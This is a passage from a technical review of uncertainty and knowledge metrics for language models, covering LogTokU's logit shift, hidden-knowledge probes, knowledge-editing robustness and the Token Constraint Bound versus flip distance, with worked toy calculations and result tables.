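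This shift doesn't affect what the model writes. Greedy decoding picks the same token with or without it, and sampling probabilities are unchanged at any temperature. The shift also doesn't change the flip distance, which is the length of the shortest change to the hidden state that replaces the top token. LogTokU could therefore rise or fall while robustness stays fixed, which is one good reason to treat them as separate measures. But any knowledge that is visible in the logits and missing from the probabilities must then be in the common shift.

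The shift can even make the formulas give meaningless results. Subtracting 25 from both logits in the first pair gives (−5, −7), which leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes the epistemic uncertainty −0.2. If the method counts negative logits as zero evidence, the uncertainty is instead 1, the maximum.

LogTokU's good results don't show that the shift is informative either. The average of the top K logits equals the average over the whole vocabulary plus the gap between the two averages. A common shift changes only the vocabulary average. The gap depends on differences between logits, so it can be computed from the probabilities, and it may be what detects the errors. An easy test would be to subtract the vocabulary average from every logit, recompute LogTokU and see whether the AUROC falls.

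### Whether training controls the shift

Training could still tie the shift to knowledge, even though the shift doesn't affect the output. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p for the correct token. Its derivative with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1, and its derivative with respect to any other logit is that token's probability. Since the probabilities add up to one, the derivatives add up to zero.

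In the toy model, when Canberra is the correct answer, the derivatives are −0.295, 0.260 and 0.035. A training step of size 1 applied directly to the logits changes them from 4, 3 and 1 to 4.295, 2.740 and 0.965. Their total stays at 8, so cross-entropy does not directly change the common shift.

Ma and colleagues recognise that cross-entropy ignores the shift, but they argue that training constrains it anyway. In one of their two arguments, they rewrite cross-entropy as the loss used in evidential deep learning plus a remainder, which they interpret as a constraint on the size of the logits. The algebra is correct, but shifting the logits changes the two parts by equal and opposite amounts, so the remainder does not constrain the shift. For example, if the first token is correct, the logits (20, 18) give an evidential loss of 0.644 and a remainder of −0.517, while (30, 28) give 0.660 and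 −0.533. The total is 0.127 in both cases.

The other argument is a proof that no training step lowers the sum of the top K logits. In the toy model with K = 2, the sum rises from 7 to 7.035, and Melbourne's logit falls by the same 0.035. This widens the gap between the top tokens and the rest, but that change is also visible in the probabilities. The proof also assumes that the correct token is already among the top K. If Melbourne had been correct, the same step would have lowered the sum to 6.035.

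The reply's remaining point is that training cannot adjust each logit separately, because the logits share weights. Training changes the output embeddings and the weights that produce the hidden state, and these changes affect many logits at once. Suppose training moves the toy hidden state one step in the direction that most reduces the loss, from (2, 1) to about (2.33, 0.71). The logits become 4.66, 3.04 and 0.71, and their total rises to about 8.4. So training can move the common level indirectly, and it might well move it further for material that the model sees often.

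Absolute logits are not guaranteed to track exposure, however. Adding the list (0, 5) to every output embedding in the toy model raises every logit by 5 at the hidden state (2, 1) and changes no logit at the hidden state (3, 0). The altered model still gives the same probabilities as the original for every possible prompt. In the original, the epistemic uncertainty with K = 2 is 0.222 at the first state and 0.182 at the second, so LogTokU implies that the model knows more about the second. In the altered model, the values are 0.105 and 0.182, so LogTokU implies the opposite. Whether absolute logits track exposure in a real model is an empirical question.

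Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) concede much of this in *Semantic Energy*, a follow-up with the same lead author. They write that cross-entropy is unaffected by the scale of the logits. They attribute any useful behaviour to the model's starting weights and to regularisation, the penalties that keep weights small during training. They suggest that a better measure may require changing the training loss.

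### Later evidence

Semantic Energy samples several answers and groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does, then averages the negative raw logits of their tokens. If five sampled answers all mean the same thing, semantic entropy is zero whatever their logits are. The energy is −20 if their tokens have an average logit of 20, and −15 if the average is 15, which counts as less certain.

Ma, Pan and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B on one Chinese and one English set of factual questions. Semantic Energy had an AUROC of 75% to 81%, 3 to 6 points higher than semantic entropy. On questions where every sampled answer had the same meaning, Semantic Energy had a modest AUROC of 59% to 67%. Semantic entropy has an AUROC of 50% on these questions by construction, because agreement between samples cannot reveal the errors. Semantic entropy was the only baseline, with no comparison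 to plain token probability, so the result does not show that the common shift contributed anything.

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trained a small classifier to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. For each token of the robot's planned action, the classifier receives the entropy, the negative log-probability and LogTokU's two uncertainties. When trained on steps that people had labelled individually, it asked for help at 47% of steps in failed attempts and 5% in successful ones, compared with 12% and 3% for a threshold on entropy. The classifier also learned how the numbers change over time, so the improvement is not evidence for LogTokU in particular.

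Dirichlet methods may work better when a model is trained to use them. *UT-ACA* (2026) tested ways of detecting unreliable tokens from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The logit margin performed close to chance, while a Dirichlet classifier trained on labelled hidden states had a mean accuracy of 71%. The classifier is closer to the original idea of evidential deep learning, in which a model is trained to output evidence. LogTokU instead takes its evidence from models that weren't trained to provide it.

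Most commercial models do not expose their logits, so LogTokU cannot be applied to them directly. In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a small open model as a proxy. They collect the closed model's answers to 100 prompts and train the proxy to imitate them, while training a second network to tell the imitations from the originals. They then run the closed model's answer through the proxy and apply LogTokU's formulas to the proxy's logits.

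The same paper tested ordinary LogTokU on two open models. These are the AUROCs in percent:

| Model | Dataset | Entropy | LogTokU | Trained proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | TruthfulQA | 67.3 | 72.2 | 80.2 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | BioASQ (biomedicine) | 59.7 | 59.0 | 70.5 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | TriviaQA | 59.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 65.9 | 66.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | BioASQ | 64.7 | 64.5 | 65.7 |
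| Qwen3-32B | TriviaQA | 66.6 | 75.2 | 69.4 |

LogTokU outperforms entropy in three of the six comparisons and matches it in the others. The paper reports variations of up to 5 points around these figures, so only the last of the three leads is large enough to be convincing.

The proxy's success is harder to reconcile with the idea that logits measure a model's own knowledge. It had a higher AUROC than the large model's own logits in five of the six cases, which Cui and colleagues suggest is because small models are less overconfident. They also tested the proxy, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, before training it on the larger model's answers. On TruthfulQA, this untrained proxy had an AUROC of 78.0% for errors by LLaMA-2 70B, 72.3% for Qwen3-32B and 77.8% for GPT-4. Training added no more than 3 points. The untrained proxy had never been fitted to GPT-4's answers, so its logits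 cannot be measuring what GPT-4's weights contain. They more likely reflect how familiar the question and answer are to language models in general.

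## How strongly a single fact is encoded

LogTokU and the uncertainty scores rate one answer to one question. Other metrics measure how strongly a model encodes a fact, such as Canberra being the capital of Australia, which it may use to answer many different questions.

A model can "know" a fact in several senses. It stores the fact if its weights encode it, has access to it if it can produce the fact when asked, and is confident in it if it gives the answer a high probability. Similarly, a person who can't recall a name but recognises it on hearing it has stored the name without having full access to it. Researchers often want to measure storage, but they can only observe what the model computes in response to a prompt, so they need further evidence to determine what is stored.

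### The rank of the correct answer

The simplest metric is the rank of the correct token for filling a blank in a sentence, such as "Barack Obama is married to ___". The experimenter sorts all tokens from most to least probable, and the rank is the position of "Michelle" in that list. Petroni and colleagues used such fill-in tests in 2019.

Pezeshkpour (2023), in *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, raises three objections to rank. Rank can change a lot when the wording changes, and it encourages a yes-or-no view of knowledge. It also ignores probabilities, so a correct token that comes first gets the same rank whether its probability is 0.93 or 0.40.

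### The effect of telling the model the fact

Pezeshkpour's alternative assumes that giving a model a fact it already encodes should barely change its prediction. The experimenter computes the model's probabilities for filling a blank in a sentence, instils the fact, and computes them again. Explicit instillation puts the fact in the prompt: "Barack Obama is married to Michelle Obama. Barack Obama is married to ___". Implicit instillation changes the model's weights by fine-tuning it on the sentence that states the fact.

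There are two ways to measure the change. If P is the distribution before the fact is instilled and Q the distribution afterwards, they are

Entropy difference = H(P) − H(Q)

KL(P‖Q) = P_1 ln(P_1/Q_1) + P_2 ln(P_2/Q_2) + … + P_V ln(P_V/Q_V)

The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the distributions token by token. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of it, but the reported scores are positive, so the sign is omitted here.) Both measures are zero if the prediction stays the same.

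Suppose three models start with different probabilities for which city is Australia's capital. After the experimenter instils the fact, all three give Canberra 0.95, Sydney 0.04 and Melbourne 0.01.

| Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne before | Rank of Canberra | Entropy difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93, 0.05, 0.02 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 0.705, 0.260, 0.035 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 0.04, 0.95, 0.01 | 2 | 0.00 | 2.88 |

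Rank doesn't distinguish the first two models, although the second encodes the fact less strongly. The entropy difference distinguishes them, but it fails on the third model, which gave Sydney as high a probability beforehand as it gave Canberra afterwards. That model's entropy doesn't change, which wrongly implies that it already encoded the correct capital. The KL divergence is largest for this model, as it should be.

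Pezeshkpour tested the metrics by fine-tuning two older language models, BERT and T5, on facts stated in fewer and fewer words, from "John is married to [Niki]" to "William [Sophia]". The models should have learned more from the fuller sentences. Given two such facts, KL divergence identified the one the model should know better 74.5% of the time for BERT and 67.8% for T5. The entropy difference was right 72.2% and 66.4% of the time, and rank only 51.6% and 30.9%.

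The experiment shows that the new metrics are finer than rank, but not that they measure storage. It tested every fact with the full sentence. A model could store the link between William and Sophia and still fail to complete "William is married to" because it has never seen the fact in that form.

Results on real text were mixed. Pezeshkpour had InstructGPT write paragraphs about popular entities and compared the KL scores of the facts it got right and wrong. Correct facts were expected to have lower scores. On average they did for places of birth (1.34, against 2.50 for wrong facts), but not for shared borders (0.25, against 0.16).

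Explicit instillation takes much less compute than fine-tuning, and the two methods gave strongly correlated scores. Most of the mismatches involved locations and languages, such as capitals and official languages. Because the formula treats a small change as a sign of strong knowledge, explicit instillation can overrate a model that ignored the sentence. If the third model moved only from 0.95 to 0.94 for Sydney, and from 0.04 to 0.05 for Canberra, the KL divergence would be about 0.001, and the model would seem to know the capital extremely well.

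Models sometimes resist the prompt in this way. *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (2024) describes a prompt that said the answer was now "English", but the logit of the old answer, "French", remained 0.516 higher. A low KL score is therefore evidence of knowledge only if the correct answer is the most probable one after the fact is instilled. Even then, the score mostly measures the model's confidence on one prompt.

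### "Robust knowledge" without a disturbance

*COMPARISONQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines uncertainty with correctness. Its benchmark has 283,000 pairs of multiple-choice questions. Each pair contains the same question about a common entity and a rare one of the same type, such as two universities, so that differences between questions don't distort the comparison.

The study uses an entity's number of relationships in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, as a stand-in for how often the entity appears in training data, which was not counted. Common entities have more than 185 relationships and rare ones fewer than 107. With examples in the prompt, Llama-3 8B correctly answered 75.6% of the questions about common entities and 61.0% of those about rare ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 93.9% and 86.5%.

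They then sort each model's results into four groups:

| Uncertainty | Answer | How Zong and colleagues interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Correct | The model has "robust knowledge" |
| High | Incorrect | The model lacks the knowledge |
| High | Correct | Its memory is vague, or clues in the question gave the answer away |
| Low | Incorrect | It recalled something false, or the other options misled it |

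For open models, uncertainty is the perplexity of the correct answer written as a statement, without the other options. It counts as low if it is below the model's own average on the benchmark. Halving every perplexity would also halve the average and leave every question in the same group, so the labels can't be used to compare how much different models know.

The perplexity also covers the entity's name, so a rare name can raise it even when the model has encoded the fact. Because perplexity is measured on the correct statement, low uncertainty with an incorrect answer shows that the model assigned the correct statement a relatively high probability but selected another option. This looks more like a failure to access the fact than confidence in the error.

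Zong and colleagues use "robust" to mean confident and correct, which is misleading because they never retest those answers to see whether they are stable under disturbance. Their second round, in which the model must judge each of the four options true or false as a separate statement, retests only the last two groups in the table.

These are the accuracies in percent before and after the second round:

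| Model | Common, first | Common, second | Rare, first | Rare, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.7 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.8 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.9 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 55.9 |

Part of the large drop for rare entities probably comes from the test's design. Uncertainty is higher for rare entities, so more of their correct answers are likely to go to the second round. That round is also much stricter, because a model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently, gets all four right only 66% of the time.

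### Knowledge that a model does not express

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the weights. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, test for "hidden knowledge", which a model encodes internally but does not express. They collect many candidate answers to a question, pair every correct answer with every incorrect one, and define knowledge as

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

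A model has full knowledge of the question if K = 1. K depends on how one scores the answers. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores can also use its hidden states. If an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score, the model has hidden knowledge.

Their example asks Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

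| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above three incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight pairs. K depends only on the ranking, so the probe's K is 1 even though its highest probability is below one half.

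Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. The probe gave a higher K than any external score for every model and every type of question. The probe's K averaged 40% higher than the best external score's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, which shows that a model can often verify an answer it is unlikely to produce.

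In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the experimenters added the correct answer to the candidates wherever it was missing.

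The experiment's design makes it less likely that the probe learned from its training examples what a plausible answer looks like, instead of reading a stored fact. The training questions did not reveal the facts in the test, and the probe had to rank answers to the same question, most of them plausible enough for the model to have generated them. Its correct training examples were also greedy answers, which have high probability under the model, so a probe that had merely learned to prefer probable answers would have ranked the never-generated ones low. Still, the experiment used only one wording of each question, and the model might have generated some of the "hidden" facts in response to another.

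*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests access without a probe. It supplies the first token of the correct answer and lets the model produce the rest. As a control, it supplies the first tokens of incorrect answers of the same type that were equally probable beforehand. If only the correct start helps, the model must have stored something about the answer.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model's own rare correct answers. Recall improved although the training added no new facts, so at least some earlier errors occurred because the model failed to retrieve facts it had already encoded. The method only works if the model occasionally produces the correct answer, so it can't easily improve recall of the facts that Gekhman and colleagues never saw in 1,000 samples.

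The best models may now fail mainly at recalling facts they have already encoded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) measures encoding and recall separately and finds that the strongest models encode over 95% of the facts in its benchmark. Recall failures are concentrated in rare facts and reversed questions, such as asking which book an author wrote when the training text mostly named the author of a given book. Poor accuracy on rare entities, as in ComparisonQA, is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't encoded the facts. The 95% figure covers only facts from Wikipedia, though, and models may well encode a smaller share of more obscure facts.

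### Knowledge about an entity

A probe can also estimate how much a model knows about a person, place or thing from the name alone. Gottesman and Geva (2024) built one, called KEEN, in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. They give the model the text "This document describes" followed by a name, and record hidden states at the name's last token from three layers about three quarters of the way up the network. They rescale and average these states, then train a linear probe on the result to predict the share of questions about the entity that the model answers correctly. Pythia 12B, for example, answered 67% of 12 questions about George Washington correctly.

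For entities absent from KEEN's training data, its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with actual accuracy across six models (1 would be perfect and 0 no relationship). Another version predicted what share of a generated biography's claims Wikipedia supports, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.77 for the two models tested.

The KEEN probe must detect more than fame, because the number of visits to an entity's Wikipedia page had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32 with accuracy on the questions. The comparison was closer for biographies. When Gottesman and Geva used the logarithm of page visits, the correlation for Vicuna 13B rose to 0.65, almost the same as KEEN's 0.66.

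A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that the score follows what a model has learned. After Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2 on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, KEEN's scores for those entities rose, while scores for other entities tended to fall.

KEEN does not measure whether the model knows a particular fact, such as Washington's birthplace. Its training labels record which questions the model answered correctly, so it predicts how much knowledge the model can access. The labels treat a fact that the model stores but never produces as missing.

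### Resistance to editing

One might also call a fact strong if it is hard to replace. Weight editing changes some of a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to a question about a fact, ideally without affecting anything else. Two popular methods, ROME and MEMIT, calculate changes to the layers assumed to store the fact.

In *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) tested whether edits take less well when the model finds the new fact improbable. They used two quantities:

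Perplexingness = −ln P(new answer) before the edit

Ineffectiveness = −ln P(new answer) after the edit

A new answer with a probability of 0.01 before the edit has a perplexingness of 4.6. Across 2,000 false facts, three models and four editing methods, the two quantities were always positively correlated, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.64.

This correlation is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. Suppose an edit multiplies the probability of every new answer by 50. An answer that starts at 0.01 ends at 0.5, and one that starts at 0.0001 ends at 0.005. The correlation would be perfect, even though the edit had the same effect on both answers. The factor by which the probability changes would be a better measure of resistance than the final probability.

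Ge and colleagues also compared edits at two levels of a hierarchy. A specific edit might change "A British Shorthair is a kind of cat" to "a kind of dog", and a more abstract one might change "A cat is a kind of animal" to "a kind of plant". The models assigned lower probabilities to the more abstract false facts. MEMIT edited abstract facts significantly less well than specific ones in two GPT-2 models, and ROME did so in one of them. Fine-tuning methods showed no significant difference, and neither did any method in the larger GPT-J.

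Ge and colleagues found no significant correlation between the probability a model gave its original answer and the success of the edit. At least in these small, older models, a fact's resistance to editing is not the same as the model's confidence in it.

Edits to popular facts seem to be less reliable, but mainly when someone rewords the question. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, measured popularity by visits to the subject's Wikipedia page and by its number of connections in a database. Edits to popular facts worked well on the original prompt. On reworded prompts, ROME's success rate was about 14 points below its average for heavily visited subjects and 21 points below for highly connected ones. MEMIT's was 11 and 13 points below its average.

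The old answers also sometimes came back after editing. After a ROME edit, Llama-2-7B gave the new answer on 99.9% of direct prompts. When a related Wikipedia passage preceded the question, it gave the new answer only 55.7% of the time and the original answer 26.3% of the time. Ma, Ju and colleagues had removed the original answer from the passage, so it presumably came from the model's weights. They conclude that editing suppresses the old fact without erasing it.

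*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) supports this conclusion more directly. It used a few edited facts to train a mask that switches off a small set of weights. The same mask also recovered the original answers for other edited facts it wasn't trained on. The model must still have contained information about those answers, so the edits had blocked access to it. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the model stored the old fact weakly.

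A failed edit is also weak evidence that the old fact was strongly encoded. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, edited only facts that each model had verifiably got wrong. One fine-tuning method, which scored almost 100% on earlier benchmarks, corrected only about 60% of the errors in Llama2-7B. The earlier scores were partly inflated because the model had answered 37% to 61% of the questions in those benchmarks correctly before any edit. But many corrections failed even though the model had shown no sign of encoding the right answer. Success also varied widely between editing methods, so resistance to editing depends partly on the method.

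Facts also differ in how well they survive later training. According to *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), fine-tuning a model on something else damages edited facts more than facts learned in pretraining. The paper suggests that pretraining presents a fact in many phrasings and spreads it over several layers, whereas an edit often uses one phrasing and changes only certain layers. If so, two facts could have the same probability on a test prompt but differ greatly in how well they survive fine-tuning.

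## How far the hidden state can move before the next token changes

A model can encode a fact firmly and still produce another answer when something disturbs its computation. These disturbances are easiest to study in the last hidden state, because the logits are just this state multiplied by the output embeddings. We can therefore calculate exactly how far the state must move before a different token has the highest logit.

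The Token Constraint Bound (TCB) measures how far the hidden state can move before the next-token probabilities change by more than a chosen amount. This can differ greatly from how far the state can move before the most likely token changes.

### The Token Constraint Bound

Liu and colleagues, whose paper also appeared at the ICLR conference as *How Stable is the Next Token?*, start from the sensitivity of each probability to the hidden state. As before, ln p_i is the logit z_i minus ln(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_V)), which is the same for every token. When h moves, z_i changes at a rate given by its embedding, w_i. The shared term changes at a rate given by the mean embedding, in which each token counts in proportion to its probability:

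μ = p_1 w_1 + p_2 w_2 + … + p_V w_V

So ln p_i changes at the rate w_i − μ, and p_i itself changes at the rate p_i (w_i − μ). This rate is a list with one number for each entry of the hidden state. Stacking the lists for all the tokens gives a table called the Jacobian, J. Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its entries:

‖J‖_F = √(p_1² ‖w_1 − μ‖² + p_2² ‖w_2 − μ‖² + … + p_V² ‖w_V − μ‖²)

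If the hidden state moves by a small step Δh, the probabilities change by a list Δp whose length is, to a first approximation, at most ‖J‖_F × ‖Δh‖. The change therefore stays within a tolerance ε as long as the step is no longer than

TCB = ε / ‖J‖_F

Tokens whose embeddings lie far from the mean make the prediction more sensitive, but unlikely tokens contribute very little because their probabilities are squared. In the toy model, the mean embedding is about (1.67, 0.29).

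| Token | Probability | Squared distance from the mean | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.705 | 0.196 | 0.097 |
| Sydney | 0.260 | 0.947 | 0.064 |
| Melbourne | 0.035 | 3.287 | 0.004 |

The contributions add up to 0.165, and the square root of that is 0.406. With ε = 1, which Liu and colleagues use in all their experiments, the TCB is 1 / 0.406, or 2.46.

### The flip distance

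To find the shortest change that replaces the top token, suppose that token is k and consider one rival, j. After a step Δh, the margin between them is

(z_k − z_j) + (w_k − w_j)·Δh

The step closes the margin fastest if it points directly against w_k − w_j. A step of length r in that direction reduces the margin by r × ‖w_k − w_j‖, so the two tokens tie when r equals the margin divided by the distance between their embeddings. The flip distance is the smallest such value over all rivals:

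Flip distance = minimum over j of (z_k − z_j) / ‖w_k − w_j‖

The result predates today's language models. *DeepFool* (2015) similarly derives the smallest disturbance that fools a linear classifier with several classes, by finding the nearest boundary and moving straight to it.

In the toy model, the hidden state is 1 / 1.41 = 0.71 from a tie between Canberra and Sydney and 3 / 2.24 = 1.34 from a tie between Canberra and Melbourne, so the flip distance is 0.71. The nearest tie is at (1.5, 1.5), where Canberra and Sydney both have a logit of 3. The earlier move from (2, 1) to (1.4, 1.6) was 0.85 long and flipped the answer, while the move to (1.6, 1.4) was 0.57 long and didn't. The TCB of 2.46 is more than three times the flip distance.

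The token that the hidden state can reach with the smallest move is not always the second most likely one. If the second most likely token has a margin of 1 and an embedding 1 unit from the top token's, the hidden state must move 1 unit to reach it. A third token with a margin of 3 is only half a unit away if its embedding is 6 units from the top token's.

A flip distance measures how far the hidden state must move in the worst direction, the one that changes the next token soonest. A random step of the same length is much less likely to change the token. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a random step of length r typically moves the state only about r/64 towards a given boundary, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. A random step would therefore typically need to be about 128 units long to cover a flip distance of 2.

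The flip distance also depends on the scale of the model's hidden states. Doubling every hidden state and halving every output embedding would leave the predictions unchanged but double every flip distance. Comparisons between models therefore need some correction, such as dividing each flip distance by the typical length of that model's hidden states.

Many models rescale the hidden state to a standard length before computing the logits. The nearest state where two tokens tie for the highest logit may have a different length. If so, the model can't produce that state, and the shortest possible change is longer than the formula gives.

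### The same probabilities at different distances

The next calculations follow from the two formulas and are not published results. They use a vocabulary of two tokens with logits of 20 and 18, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The tokens' embeddings are 1 unit apart in one version and 4 units apart in the other.

| Distance between embeddings | Probabilities | Entropy | Flip distance | TCB (ε = 1) |
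|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.37 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The second prediction is four times easier to flip, although both have the same probabilities and entropy. LogTokU can't distinguish them either, because their logits are also the same.

The margin can stay the same because the hidden states differ. Suppose the embeddings differ only in their first number. The margin is then that difference times the first number of the hidden state, or 1 × 2 in the first version and 4 × 0.5 in the second. The second hidden state is closer to the boundary, but the larger gap between the embeddings keeps the margin at 2.

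This is the best argument for looking beyond probabilities, and both TCB and the flip distance support it. How much it matters in practice depends on how much the distances between embeddings vary within a model. If the top token's embedding were always about the same distance from those of competing tokens, the flip distance would rank predictions in the same order as the logit margin, which is simpler to compute.

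### Thousands of tied tokens

The two measures part ways when a prediction has many plausible continuations. Liu and colleagues describe how many there are with the effective vocabulary size:

V_eff = 1 / (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_V²)

The effective number of tokens is 1 when one token has all the probability and 100 when 100 tokens share it equally. It is 1.27 for probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and 1.77 for the toy model. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) proposes a related measure, the Branching Factor, for the effective number of plausible next steps while a model is writing.

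Suppose 10,000 tokens are equally likely and each embedding is at distance 1 from the mean. Each token contributes (1/10,000)² × 1 to the sum, so the total is 1/10,000 and the Frobenius norm is 0.01. With ε = 1, the TCB is 100. The flip distance is 0, because all the tokens are tied and even a tiny change in the hidden state can determine which one ranks first.

In another prediction, one token has a probability of 99% and a single rival has the rest. If all the embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, this prediction has a flip distance of 3.2 and a TCB of about 50, half that of the 10,000-way tie. Someone using TCB to find fragile predictions would therefore pick this nearly certain one before the tie, even though a disturbance of any size can change the tie's top token.

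When 10,000 tokens share the probability, a small step changes each share very little, and TCB correctly reflects this. But part of the effect comes from measuring the change by its Euclidean length. Replacing an even spread over 10,000 tokens with an even spread over 10,000 completely different tokens moves all of the probability, yet the Euclidean length of that change is only √(2/10,000), or about 0.014. A tolerance that would be strict for a peaked distribution can therefore allow almost any change to a flat one.

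TCB therefore measures how quickly the whole distribution changes, not whether the top token stays the same. Changes in the whole distribution may be more relevant under sampled decoding, where the probabilities determine how often each answer appears. Under greedy decoding, only the top token matters, so the flip distance is the right measure.

### A tolerance that protects the top token

Perhaps a better choice of ε could make TCB protect the top token. To bring the runner-up level with the top token, the probabilities must change by a list whose length is at least

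(p_k − p_j) / √2

The shortest change that removes the top token's lead moves half the gap in probability from the top token to the runner-up. Any tolerance above the length of this change permits changes that let the runner-up overtake the top token. Since the gap can't exceed 1, the tolerance must never exceed 0.71, so the experimental setting of ε = 1 is always too large. For example, a change of length 1 can turn probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 into 0.17 and 0.83.

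Liu and colleagues define ε as a small tolerance and mention 0.01 as a typical value in an appendix, but they use 1 in the experiments. They justify this by noting that they compare only relative values. This is valid for ranking predictions, because changing ε multiplies every TCB by the same number. But with ε set to 1, the values can't serve as safe distances, which is how the paper introduces them.

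Choosing the largest tolerance that keeps the top token the same doesn't solve the problem either. For probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, that tolerance is 0.54. With embeddings 1 unit apart, the TCB is then 0.54 × 6.7 = 3.6, but the top token changes once the hidden state has moved a distance of 2.

The error comes from the first-order approximation, which assumes that the sensitivity at the starting point stays constant as the state moves. When a prediction is confident, the probabilities barely change at first, then change faster as the state approaches the boundary, and fastest at a tie. The approximation therefore fails over the distance needed for a flip, but it works well for a tolerance of 0.01, where the TCB is 0.067 and the probabilities reach the tolerance after a step of 0.066.

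For two tokens with a margin of m and embeddings a distance D apart, the flip distance is m/D. The TCB with the protective tolerance is sinh(m)/D, where sinh(m) = (exp(m) − exp(−m))/2. Since sinh(m) is larger than m for every positive margin, this version of TCB overstates the flip distance. The table uses D = 1.

| Logit margin | Top probability | Flip distance | TCB, protective tolerance | TCB, ε = 1 |
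|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 5 | 74 | 106 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 10 | about 11,000 | about 15,600 |

The protective version is accurate when the top two tokens have similar scores, but it is useless for confident predictions, because TCB grows exponentially with the margin while the distance needed to change the next token grows only in proportion to it.

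This can reverse the ranking of two predictions. A prediction with a margin of 5 and embeddings 10 units apart has a flip distance of 0.5 and a TCB of 10.6. Another with a margin of 2 and embeddings 1 unit apart has a flip distance of 2 and a TCB of 6.7. The first has the higher TCB, although the smallest shift that changes the next token is four times as large for the second.

For greedy decoding, there seems to be little reason to accept these errors, because the flip distance and TCB take a similar amount of computation. Both need the hidden state and the output embeddings. The flip distance uses the distance from the top token's embedding to every other token's, while TCB uses the distance from the mean embedding to every token's.

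### What the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B found

Liu and colleagues calculated correlations between TCB and two simpler measures, once on 309 diverse prompts and once on 360 prompts altered to produce confident predictions.

| Pair of measures | Diverse prompts | Confident prompts |
|---|---|---|
| TCB and effective vocabulary size | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| TCB and logit margin | −0.40 | 0.62 |
| Logit margin and effective vocabulary size | −0.41 | −0.60 |

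The 10,000-way tie is an extreme case of the pattern on the diverse prompts. TCB was higher when more tokens shared the probability and tended to be lower when one token clearly led. Liu and colleagues interpret the high TCB as stability that comes from a flat distribution. The probabilities change little in these cases, even though the top token is easy to replace.

On the confident prompts, TCB rose with the margin, as the formulas predict. The reported correlations are Pearson correlations, which measure how well a straight line fits the data. A straight line poorly describes a quantity that grows exponentially, and a few very large values can dominate the result. Rank correlations would show more clearly whether the measures put predictions in the same order.

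The word problem about Felix, the tree trimmer, gives a glimpse of this. Liu and colleagues tried eight prompts, seven of which included the irrelevant remark that he works seven days a week. All seven led to wrong answers. These are five of the eight:

| Prompt | Accuracy | V_eff | Logit margin | TCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no irrelevant remark | 100% | 1.54 | 3.25 | 8.20 |
| Remark, worked examples, "Let's think step by step" | 0% | 1.44 | 2.09 | 10.95 |
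| Remark, worked examples, "You are a brilliant mathematician" | 0% | 1.03 | 5.98 | 62.14 |
| Remark, near-identical worked example, instruction to use algebra | 0% | 1.02 | 5.55 | 103.87 |
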